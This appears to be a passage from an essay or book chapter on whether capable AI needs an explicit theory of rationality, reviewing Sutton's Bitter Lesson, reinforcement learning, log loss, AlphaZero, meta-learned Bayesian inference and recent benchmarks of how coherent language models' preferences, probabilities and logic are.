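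*Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a summary of the debate, distinguishes several reasons for pursuing "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for this research. The most modest is that becoming less confused about ideas such as logical uncertainty could help researchers notice and explain faults, even without exact equations. Ngo's doubt is a weak objection to that aim, but a much stronger one to the more ambitious hope of a theory precise enough to build an agent from.

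The modest aim is also harder to test, because almost any research might make people less confused. "Logical Induction" clarified what a reasoner with limited time can hope for, but it didn't present the theory as a method for building anything.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had come to think that technical work on making AI safe was very unlikely to advance quickly enough. This judgement about speed left open whether the theory was needed. Meanwhile, other laboratories had built far more capable systems by training them on data.

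## Learning systems that succeeded without a programmed theory of rationality

The most capable AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable weights. Companies first train them to predict text, changing the weights a little at a time to reduce the error, and then on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Nobody writes rules of inference or a theory of decision into the network, so these systems are the strongest evidence against Pollock's diagnosis.

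One measure of their ability is the *50% time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, applies it mostly to software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

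The time horizons are rough estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated them for 26 models and 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. An error that large would reduce the 27-hour horizon to about 12 hours, which is still far beyond any programming that OSCAR or Cyc could do.

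### The argument from scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, looked back over 70 years of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that use more computation beat built-in human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Within a single project the computer is more or less fixed, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that can't.

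Sutton thought that building "how we think we think" into AI systems always helps at first, then holds a field back. Chess was one of his examples. Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 with massive search. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Computer vision researchers likewise replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with neural networks.

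Sutton's warning seems clearly to apply to Pollock's theory of rationality, which describes how people think, but the knowledge that failed in Sutton's examples was about chess, speech and images rather than reasoning in general. Pollock also objected to writing in what seems sensible case by case. He wanted to replace that approach with a general theory of reasoning, while Sutton wanted designers to build in only search and learning and let the system find the rest, though even search can embody a norm, as Deep Blue's did.

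A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *The bitter lesson an article about compute vs human*, found Sutton's account of Go misleading because success also took new ideas about how to search and evaluate positions. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asked which problems this holds for.

The history is also not a controlled comparison, because the winning systems usually had far more computation as well as less built-in knowledge. Sutton could answer that their advantage was being able to use more computation. That is a good reason to build such systems, but it leaves open whether a theory of rationality would improve a learning system with the same computation.

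A defender of formal norms can also argue that the learning systems already contained norms. Training optimizes a score, and designers may have built a theory of rationality into that score.

### Expected utility in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Its aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which is the norm of expected utility with reward as the utility. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, trace optimal decisions of this kind to two sources: Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility and Richard Bellman's method for problems with several steps. Bellman's equation for the best policy is

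Q(s, a) = average of [r + max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The immediate reward is *r*, the next situation is *s′*, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The average weights each possible result by its probability.

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a parcel down a long aisle, which loses 3 points for time and battery use, or a short one, which loses 1. Delivering on time earns 10 points. The long aisle is always clear, but the short one is blocked 30% of the time. If it is blocked, the robot can wait and deliver late for 4 points, or hand the parcel to another robot for 2.

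The equation is solved backwards from the last step. Waiting is the better choice at a blockage, so being blocked is worth 4. The short aisle is worth −1 + .7 × 10 + .3 × 4 = 7.2 and the long aisle is worth −3 + 10 = 7, so the robot should take the short one. If it chose at random when blocked, the short aisle would be worth only 6.9 and the long one would be better, so the best first step depends on how the robot would choose at the second.

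That calculation uses the probability of a blockage, which a learning robot doesn't know. The robot starts with a guess of the short aisle's value, say 5, and corrects it after each trip. If the aisle is clear, the trip earns −1 + 10 = 9, and moving the guess a tenth of the way towards 9 raises it to 5.4. If the next trip is blocked, and the robot has already learned that being blocked is worth 4, that trip is worth −1 + 4 = 3 and the guess falls to 5.16. Over many trips the guess settles around 7.2, because there the 70% of trips that are clear, each worth 1.8 more than the guess, balance the 30% that are blocked, each worth 4.2 less.

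So the robot ends up with the expected utility without storing any probabilities. It still compares the values of its two options before it acts, so it is explicitly rational by Doyle's definition. Other forms of reinforcement learning adjust the choice of action directly, without comparing values, and the agents they produce are at best implicitly rational.

The robot has to try both aisles often enough to learn about them. Larger problems have too many situations to store a value for each, so a neural network has to estimate the values, and the estimates may be wrong. The theory also doesn't determine the rewards. If the designer forgets to subtract points for hitting people, the robot can follow the norm perfectly and still be dangerous.

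### Log loss and honest probabilities

A language model spends most of its early training predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. It gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, a probability of .9 gives a loss of .11 and a probability of .01 gives a loss of 4.61.

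Suppose that in the training text a certain phrase continues with "positive" 70% of the time and "negative" 30% of the time. The model's average loss depends on the probability it reports for "positive":

| Reported probability of "positive" | Loss if "positive" comes next | Loss if "negative" comes next | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .69 | .69 | .69 |
| .7 | .36 | 1.20 | .61 |
| .9 | .11 | 2.30 | .76 |
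| .99 | .01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss is lowest when the model outputs .7, the true frequency. The same is true for any frequency *p*. If the model outputs *q*, its average loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). The slope of this curve is zero only where *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = *p*.

Not every plausible score has this property. One that lacks it is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counting "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0. If the probability of "positive" is .7, the average loss for a report of *q* is .7 × (1 − *q*) + .3 × *q*, which is .42 for a report of .7 but only .30 for a report of 1. A model trained on this score would learn to report certainty whenever one word was more likely than the other. Statisticians call scores that favour the true probability *proper scoring rules*, and Fithian used several of them to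 compare estimates of time horizons.

The choice of log loss therefore puts a norm of probability into the training, but the norm applies only to the model's probabilities about text. If 70% of documents repeat a popular mistake, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the mistake a probability of 70%. A low loss on the next word also doesn't guarantee that a model's answers to different questions will be consistent, so researchers have to measure consistency separately.

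### What AlphaZero received and what it learned

AlphaZero combines both kinds of score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what its designers at DeepMind built into it. They gave the program the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They also gave it a way to describe the board as a grid, a neural network shaped to fit that grid, and a search procedure. Smaller additions included a limit on game length and some random variation in the moves it tried, scaled to the usual number of legal moves.

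The program learned everything else by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For each position, the network estimates two things: how promising each move is, and the expected result of the game. The search uses these estimates to simulate many lines of play, concentrating on good moves that it hasn't yet tried often. During training it ran 800 simulations before each move. The network then adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

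loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the actual result *z* with the predicted result *v*. If games from some position end in 60% wins, 30% draws and 10% losses, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is .6 − .1 = .5, the expected result. The second term, a log loss, brings the network's move probabilities **p** closer to π, the proportions in which the search explored the moves. The last term keeps the weights θ small. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this cycle in the earlier program AlphaGo Zero as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it.

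AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up hand-designed features, such as pawn structure and king safety, with weights that people had set partly by hand. These are the untutored intuitions that Pollock complained about. AlphaZero did better with learned estimates, which is strong evidence against handwritten chess knowledge. The match is no evidence against the norm of choosing the move with the best result, because both programs searched for that move. The two programs ran on different hardware, so even the comparison between handwritten and learned knowledge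 is inexact.

AlphaZero also departs from the theory of ideal play in how it values positions. That theory, like Stockfish, values a position by assuming that each side will choose its best move, while AlphaZero averages the estimates of the positions its search visited. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why it can make good use of a neural network, whose estimates contain errors. Suppose a player has ten equally good moves, and the network's estimates are each off by up to 0.2. Choosing the highest estimate will usually select a move that the network has overrated and pass that error back up the search, whereas in an average the errors mostly cancel. The ideal procedure assumes exact values, so a program with rough ones can do better by not following it. But averaging wasn't enough by itself, since earlier chess programs that averaged in this way were much weaker than those that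 didn't.

Pollock wanted an agent that could handle all kinds of environments, but AlphaZero isn't one. Its designers trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The program also needs exact rules for what each move will do, and nobody has such rules for everyday life. McCarthy and Hayes were trying to write rules of that kind when they ran into the frame problem.

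### Bayesian behaviour from training on many tasks

A system trained on many related tasks can learn to work out which one it is facing. Ortega and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, this amounts to learning to follow Bayes' rule.

Suppose a trainer has two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. For each training sequence, the trainer secretly picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the network has to predict each toss and is scored by log loss. In 1,000 such sequences, about 500 will start with heads, 400 of them from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss will be heads in about 400 × .8 + 100 × .2 = 340 of those 500. The network therefore minimizes its loss by giving heads a probability of .68 after seeing one head.

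Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability that it came from the first coin is .8, so the probability of another head is .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68. The trainer never told the network how many coins there were or how to revise a probability. The sequences that begin with heads come from the two coins in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires, so a network that matches the frequencies in its data also matches the rule.

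Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. For such a coin, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so after two heads and a tail it is 3/5. They used 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, then looked at the network's memory. Its states were arranged much like a table of heads and tails counts, which are all a Bayesian needs to remember. "Heads, tails" and "tails, heads" led to almost the same state.

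The mathematical result holds only if several conditions are met:

1. The real task is one of those that the training covers, and the network is able to represent the Bayesian solution.
2. Training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss.
3. There are enough training sequences.
4. The network's memory can hold everything relevant about the past, and it starts each sequence in the same state.

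Ortega and colleagues call the second condition "a very strong assumption". They add that the number of histories a network has to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of those histories, and that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises. The results on how much computation exact inference requires also apply to trained networks, although most of that computation happens during training.

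*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tested the theory with networks of the same general kind. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. Researchers can make this comparison only on tasks where they can work out the ideal behaviour, usually simple ones. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) still treats it as an important question whether neural networks can approach the Bayesian solution at all, or mostly operate in a way that Bayesian theory doesn't describe well.

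The network's starting probabilities come from the mix of training tasks. The two coins were equally common in training, so the network starts by assigning them equal probability. If nine in ten coins are later of the second kind, its first predictions will be poor, even though they are Bayesian given the prior it learned. AIXI's predictions similarly depend on the choice of programming language. Designers who train a network choose its prior by choosing the data, though they usually don't think of it as a prior.

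The same kind of learning can happen unplanned when a system with limited memory learns from one long stream of data. Ortega and colleagues warn that the designer then can't easily control what the system learns. They suggest that principles of rationality "are not necessarily pre-existent" and may emerge from a system's interaction with its surroundings. Pollock thought the theory had to come first. In the coin experiment, people needed the theory to choose the loss and understand the result, but the network could make good predictions without it.

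### Which version of the diagnosis survives

Language models can complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a programmer more than three working days, and no explicit theory of reasoning is programmed into them. This refutes the strong version of Pollock's claim, read as a claim about what AI needs. AlphaZero's search does compare options by their expected results, but that doesn't establish the claim, because one system's use of a norm doesn't show that every capable system must use it.

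The evidence is weaker for a broader conclusion that Sutton's argument suggests, that explicit theories of reasoning are a waste of effort. The success of learning doesn't prove that there are no other routes to capable AI. Symbolic AI may have stalled because it lacked a theory of rationality, even though learning later made one unnecessary. But so far only learning has led to systems with broad abilities. Pollock worked for over two decades on building an agent from an explicit theory and left the skeleton of one, though with a tiny fraction of the money and computation that language models have received.

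The weak version, that the builders need a theory, is better supported. Log loss and expected reward both come from formal theories of belief and choice, and a careless substitute such as the distance score can train a system to be overconfident. Pollock rejected these norms for real agents as too hard to calculate, and he was right about the difficulty. But a designer can use them as standards in training without making the system calculate with them, a possibility that his condition on theories left out.

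Not every training score should count as a norm of rationality. All training improves some score, so if every score counted, no learning system could be evidence against Pollock. Rewarding a system for writing code that passes its tests, for example, takes very little theory, because the designer only has to define success. This is close to the old practice of writing a program that seems sensible and judging it by its results.

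Much of the recent progress has come from rewards of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster improvement was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks.

Models do worse on tasks that have no precise test of success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from a research organisation and found that none met the standard expected of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

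Pollock's theory was meant to score arguments, so a good theory of reasoning might still give trainers a standard they lack. They could also do without one by collecting human judgments and training models to match them. The gap may be closing anyway. Newsroom America also reports that METR's rating of newer models at designing evaluations rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

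## Tests of whether language models obey the norms

Developers don't program the norms of choice, probability or logic into language models, but a trained model might follow them anyway. Researchers test this by asking a model related questions, usually in separate conversations, and checking whether its answers are consistent. For many of these tests, they don't need to know the right answers. For example, if a model gives a 60% probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% probability that it won't, it has broken a law of probability whether or not it rains.

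### Preferences

Economists test whether people's preferences are consistent by giving them budgets to spend at different prices. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys five oranges when oranges cost $2 each and apples $1, then buys five apples when the prices are reversed. Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle for $5, so no stable preference that favors more fruit over less can explain both purchases. On the usual index of consistency, where 1 is perfect, this shopper scores 0.5.

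*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above .997 on such tasks in 2023, higher than people in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to be inconsistent. Later work found that telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) built a broader benchmark, *STEER*, which divides economic rationality into many separate elements. They scored 14 models, all now out of date, and looked at the effect of model size. The benchmark produces a "report card" using a rubric the user supplies, so the user has to decide which parts of rationality matter.

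The best-known claim that coherent preferences emerge without anyone programming them comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. Then they looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

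P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 2, *y* has 1, and both have a variance of ½, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, like the collector's preferences among the three prints, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, while random choices would produce them in 25%. In larger models, the utility of an uncertain prospect was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When models had to work out the probabilities themselves, the size of the gap between the two correlated at −.68 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge.

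Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer ones, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

One objection is that a forced choice can make a model seem to have a preference when it has none. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because the model consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They therefore averaged the answers over both orders of the options, which improved the fit. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out which option a model ranks higher, but it also removes a real inconsistency from the score, since a label shouldn't affect a choice.

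In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models for this inconsistency by offering them pairs of investments with different returns and risks. After correction for the order of the options, every model favoured an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and cyclic preferences were rare. But when the two options were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two labels alike. Adding a clearly inferior third option also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. These effects matter mostly when the options are close in value.

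A more demanding test checks whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model would rather a city built a park than a car park, it shouldn't choose the car park over a better park. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often each time it improves.

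Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-step sequences passed. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could evidently detect the improvement.

This test is strict because a single reversal fails a whole sequence. If the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a reversal at only about one step in twelve. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model that makes the same choice at every step passes, and Opus 4.6's results were notably flat. The findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since utilities can predict most of a model's choices even when small reversals are common.

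### Probabilities

Betting shows how large an inconsistency in probabilities is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 related events for each. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities, with the return measured in standard deviations:

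| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | .4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | .3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | .8167 |

The first two events together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to .8167, but they add up to .7833. Suppose a trader can buy and sell bets that pay $100, at prices set by these probabilities. The trader buys bets on the two narrow ranges for $40.00 and $38.33 and sells one on the wide range for $81.67, which leaves $3.34. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the trader's two bets pays $100, which covers the $100 the trader owes on the third. If it falls anywhere else, none of the bets pays, so the trader keeps the $3.34 in both cases.

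Andrews and Sarkar divide this profit by the total stake of $300, which gives .011. Raising the first two probabilities by .011 and lowering the third by the same amount would make the forecasts coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. This ratio averaged .002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and .199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Typically, at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's 14 probabilities had to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

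A simpler test is whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) ran this and nine other checks on 5,000 sets of related questions about future events. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of .5 and .6 for two opposite outcomes. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check in more than half of the cases.

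*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that current models pass checks of this kind almost every time. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Paleka and colleagues, because Potash gave the models records from which they could work out the probabilities, while Paleka and colleagues asked about elections and other news. Potash also devised a harder test and used it to evaluate seven recent models on 90 problems.

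Suppose a model judges from a news source's record that the source has a .6 chance of being careful. It also judges that a report has a .9 chance of being true if the source is careful and a .4 chance if it isn't. By the law of total probability, it should give the report a probability of .6 × .9 + .4 × .4 = .70. Potash compared probabilities calculated this way with the answers models gave when he asked about the report directly.

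The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%. All seven models were nearly perfect on plain calculations. They had the most trouble when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence was given in words such as "usually".

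Models' answers shift with the wording of a question, so an apparent contradiction in these tests may be noise. To check for this, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's answers deviated from consistency in different directions as the wording changed, while many of Gemini's deviated in the same direction each time. Averaging several answers would help with GLM's inconsistency but not with Gemini's.

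Sensitivity to wording can itself be a failure of rationality. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to some of their questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and found that these could make GPT-OSS-120B up to ten times as incoherent. For example, if an irrelevant number raises the probability estimates for both an event and its opposite, they will add up to more than 1. Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five repetitions. But the incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one question.

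### Learning from evidence

The tests so far compare answers given on the same evidence. Bayes' rule also restricts how predictions may change as evidence comes in. With the coins of unknown bias that Ortega and colleagues used, a Bayesian gives heads a probability of 3/5 after two heads and a tail. This rises to 4/6 if the next toss is heads and falls to 3/6 if it is tails. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, so the Bayesian doesn't expect the next toss to raise or lower the probability on average. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a *martingale*.

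A language model can generate the next coin tosses itself, so researchers can check whether its predictions drift without new evidence. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck and colleagues, 2024) found violations of the martingale property on several simple synthetic tasks. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. Ortega and colleagues' small networks came much closer to Bayesian behaviour, but their training data was all coin tosses.

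*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that these violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction but argues that a good approximation is still possible. If a model's probabilities stay close to the Bayesian ones at each step, its total log loss can stay close to the Bayesian total too. For prediction, the size of the difference matters more than whether one exists. The violations are still relevant to Pollock's question because they show that a model can predict well without following Bayes' rule exactly.

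Another fault is confirmation bias, a tendency to hold on to an earlier conclusion when new information counts against it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested several models for this bias in defeasible reasoning, giving each model thousands of pieces of new information. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

### Logic

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested for contradictions by asking models the same question in different forms. One of its 350 base questions gives two premises, "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation changes the first premise to "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining", and the answer is still yes. Each base question had four reformulations, for a total of 1,750 questions, and a model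 counted as consistent on a base question only if it answered all five versions correctly.

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the sets. It did worst on reformulations like the one about the wet ground, which require inferring not-*p* from "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q*. People also seem to lack a built-in rule for this inference. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, was consistent on 96.9% of the sets.

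More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency on stacked negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" questions, the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

Models also accept invalid inferences. In *LogicSkills* (2026), they judged validity correctly about 83% of the time in English and 84% in an invented language. The similar scores suggest that they weren't relying much on the meanings of the words. But meaning does interfere when it conflicts with the logic. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often approve invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions, even when they reason step by step. An example of such a syllogism is "All cows are animals, and all birds are animals, so no birds are cows." The conclusion is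 true, but the argument is invalid, because replacing "cows" with "robins" keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false.

Departing from formal logic isn't always a mistake, since most people would find some valid inferences pointless, like the one about rain and a moon made of cheese. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) therefore scores agreement with formal logic separately from agreement with everyday judgement. An agent of the kind Pollock called anthropomorphic would also have to do well on the everyday score.

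### Does coherence rise with capability?

If coherence came automatically with general capability, builders could get it without programming any theory of rationality. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of widely differing ability and found that the more capable ones tended to have more coherent preferences. Other tests provide some support for this trend. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more coherent than the smaller Haiku 5.5 in Potash's study, and GPT-5.4 was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini in Gu and Chen's.

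Among already capable models, however, coherence often doesn't increase with size or release date. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had more coherent preferences than the full GPT-5.4, with reasoning on or off. In the stock forecasts, GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than the later and generally stronger Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so this comparison may partly reflect how much the models reasoned before answering.

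In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, switching reasoning on raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Longer reasoning isn't reliably better either. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models reasoned for 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while several less coherent ones used thousands.

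A good deal of coherence therefore emerges without anyone programming it, which is further evidence against the strong version of Pollock's diagnosis. But it emerges unevenly, and general capability is a poor predictor of which of two good models will be more coherent.

Some of the apparent progress could come from textbook problems in the training data. A model that has read many exercises on expected value may solve a familiar one without being able to apply the principle elsewhere. This would help explain the gap in Potash's results between plain calculations and problems with verbal evidence. But familiarity can't explain all of the progress, because Potash replaced the names in his factual claims with invented ones, and the models in *LogicSkills* did as well in an invented language as in English.

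### Does incoherence predict mistakes?

Several studies compared models' incoherence with the accuracy of their probabilities. For forecasts, they measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive correlation means that error tends to increase with incoherence.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
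|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, prediction-market questions | Forecasting systems | .62 or .85, depending on the measure of incoherence |
| Paleka and colleagues, questions from news articles | Forecasting systems | .49 or .66 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Ranking of 15 models | .91 |
| Potash | Answers within each of seven models | .40 to .62 |

Correlations across models might only mean that better models are better at everything, so Paleka and colleagues also compared forecasting error with error on MMLU. The correlations were .55 for the market questions and .38 for the news questions, weaker than those between forecasting error and incoherence. Measuring incoherence therefore seems to give some information about forecasting error that a general test doesn't, although they tested only a few forecasting systems.

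Some checks predict forecasting error much better than others. The best one in their study compared the probability of two events both happening with the probability of the first multiplied by that of the second given the first. If a party has a .5 chance of winning an election, and a .4 chance of passing a law if it wins, the probability of both should be .2. Failures on this check correlated at .92 and .71 with forecasting error on the two sets of questions. For the simple check on an event and its negation, the correlations were .60 and −.36, so systems that failed it more badly tended to forecast better on the second set, the news questions.

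Potash compares answers from the same model, so differences in general ability between models don't affect the comparison. Where the inconsistency was large, the direct answer was typically two to five times as far from the truth as where it was small. Some of this difference is inevitable, because when two ways of calculating the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. But inconsistency can still help someone who doesn't know the truth decide which answers to distrust.

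A forecaster's coherence doesn't show that it is accurate. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, and one that answers 50% to everything always passes the negation check. The correlation of .91 measures only how similarly coherence and accuracy rank the models. The least coherent model was about a hundred times as incoherent as the most coherent, but Brier scores ranged only from .197 to .216. Paleka and colleagues also found that adjusting forecasts to make them more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate.

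There is less evidence about decisions. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect what it does. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was offered preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. A coherent ranking in forced choices therefore doesn't show that a model will work towards what it ranks highly.

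Inconsistent preferences can matter more directly when a system uses a model's judgements to choose for someone. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for one flight and $420 for another. If money is worth the same to the traveller in both cases, the traveller should be indifferent between the flights when the second is $80 cheaper. When the researchers asked for this price difference directly, the answers often disagreed with the separate estimates, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the disagreements. A booking agent built on such a model could therefore choose a different flight depending on which of the two questions its designer used.

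## Experiments that add norms to language models

The most direct way to find out whether a norm improves a language model is to compare results with and without it, much as Heckerman compared three inference methods on the same pathologist's estimates. Researchers have added norms to a model's training, to the procedure by which it reaches an answer, and to separate programs that check the answer. A gain means little if the version with the norm also used much more computation, or if only outdated models benefit. Even if a formal method never errs, the problem must first be put into formal terms, usually by the model, and this step can introduce mistakes.

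### Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. The model recommends flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the traveller wanted. The traveller gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the case where every weight is zero, there are 5^4 − 1 = 624 possible sets of weights.

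With only 624 possible travellers, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving each traveller the same probability. After each round it rules out every traveller who would have chosen a different flight from the one chosen, averages the weights of those who remain, and recommends the flight that scores best on the averages. Suppose the average weights are −.6 for price, −.2 for duration and 0 for the rest, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. A flight with a price of .2 and a duration of .8 scores −.6 × .2 − .2 × .8 = −.28. One with a price of .7 and a duration of .1 scores −.44, so the program recommends the first.

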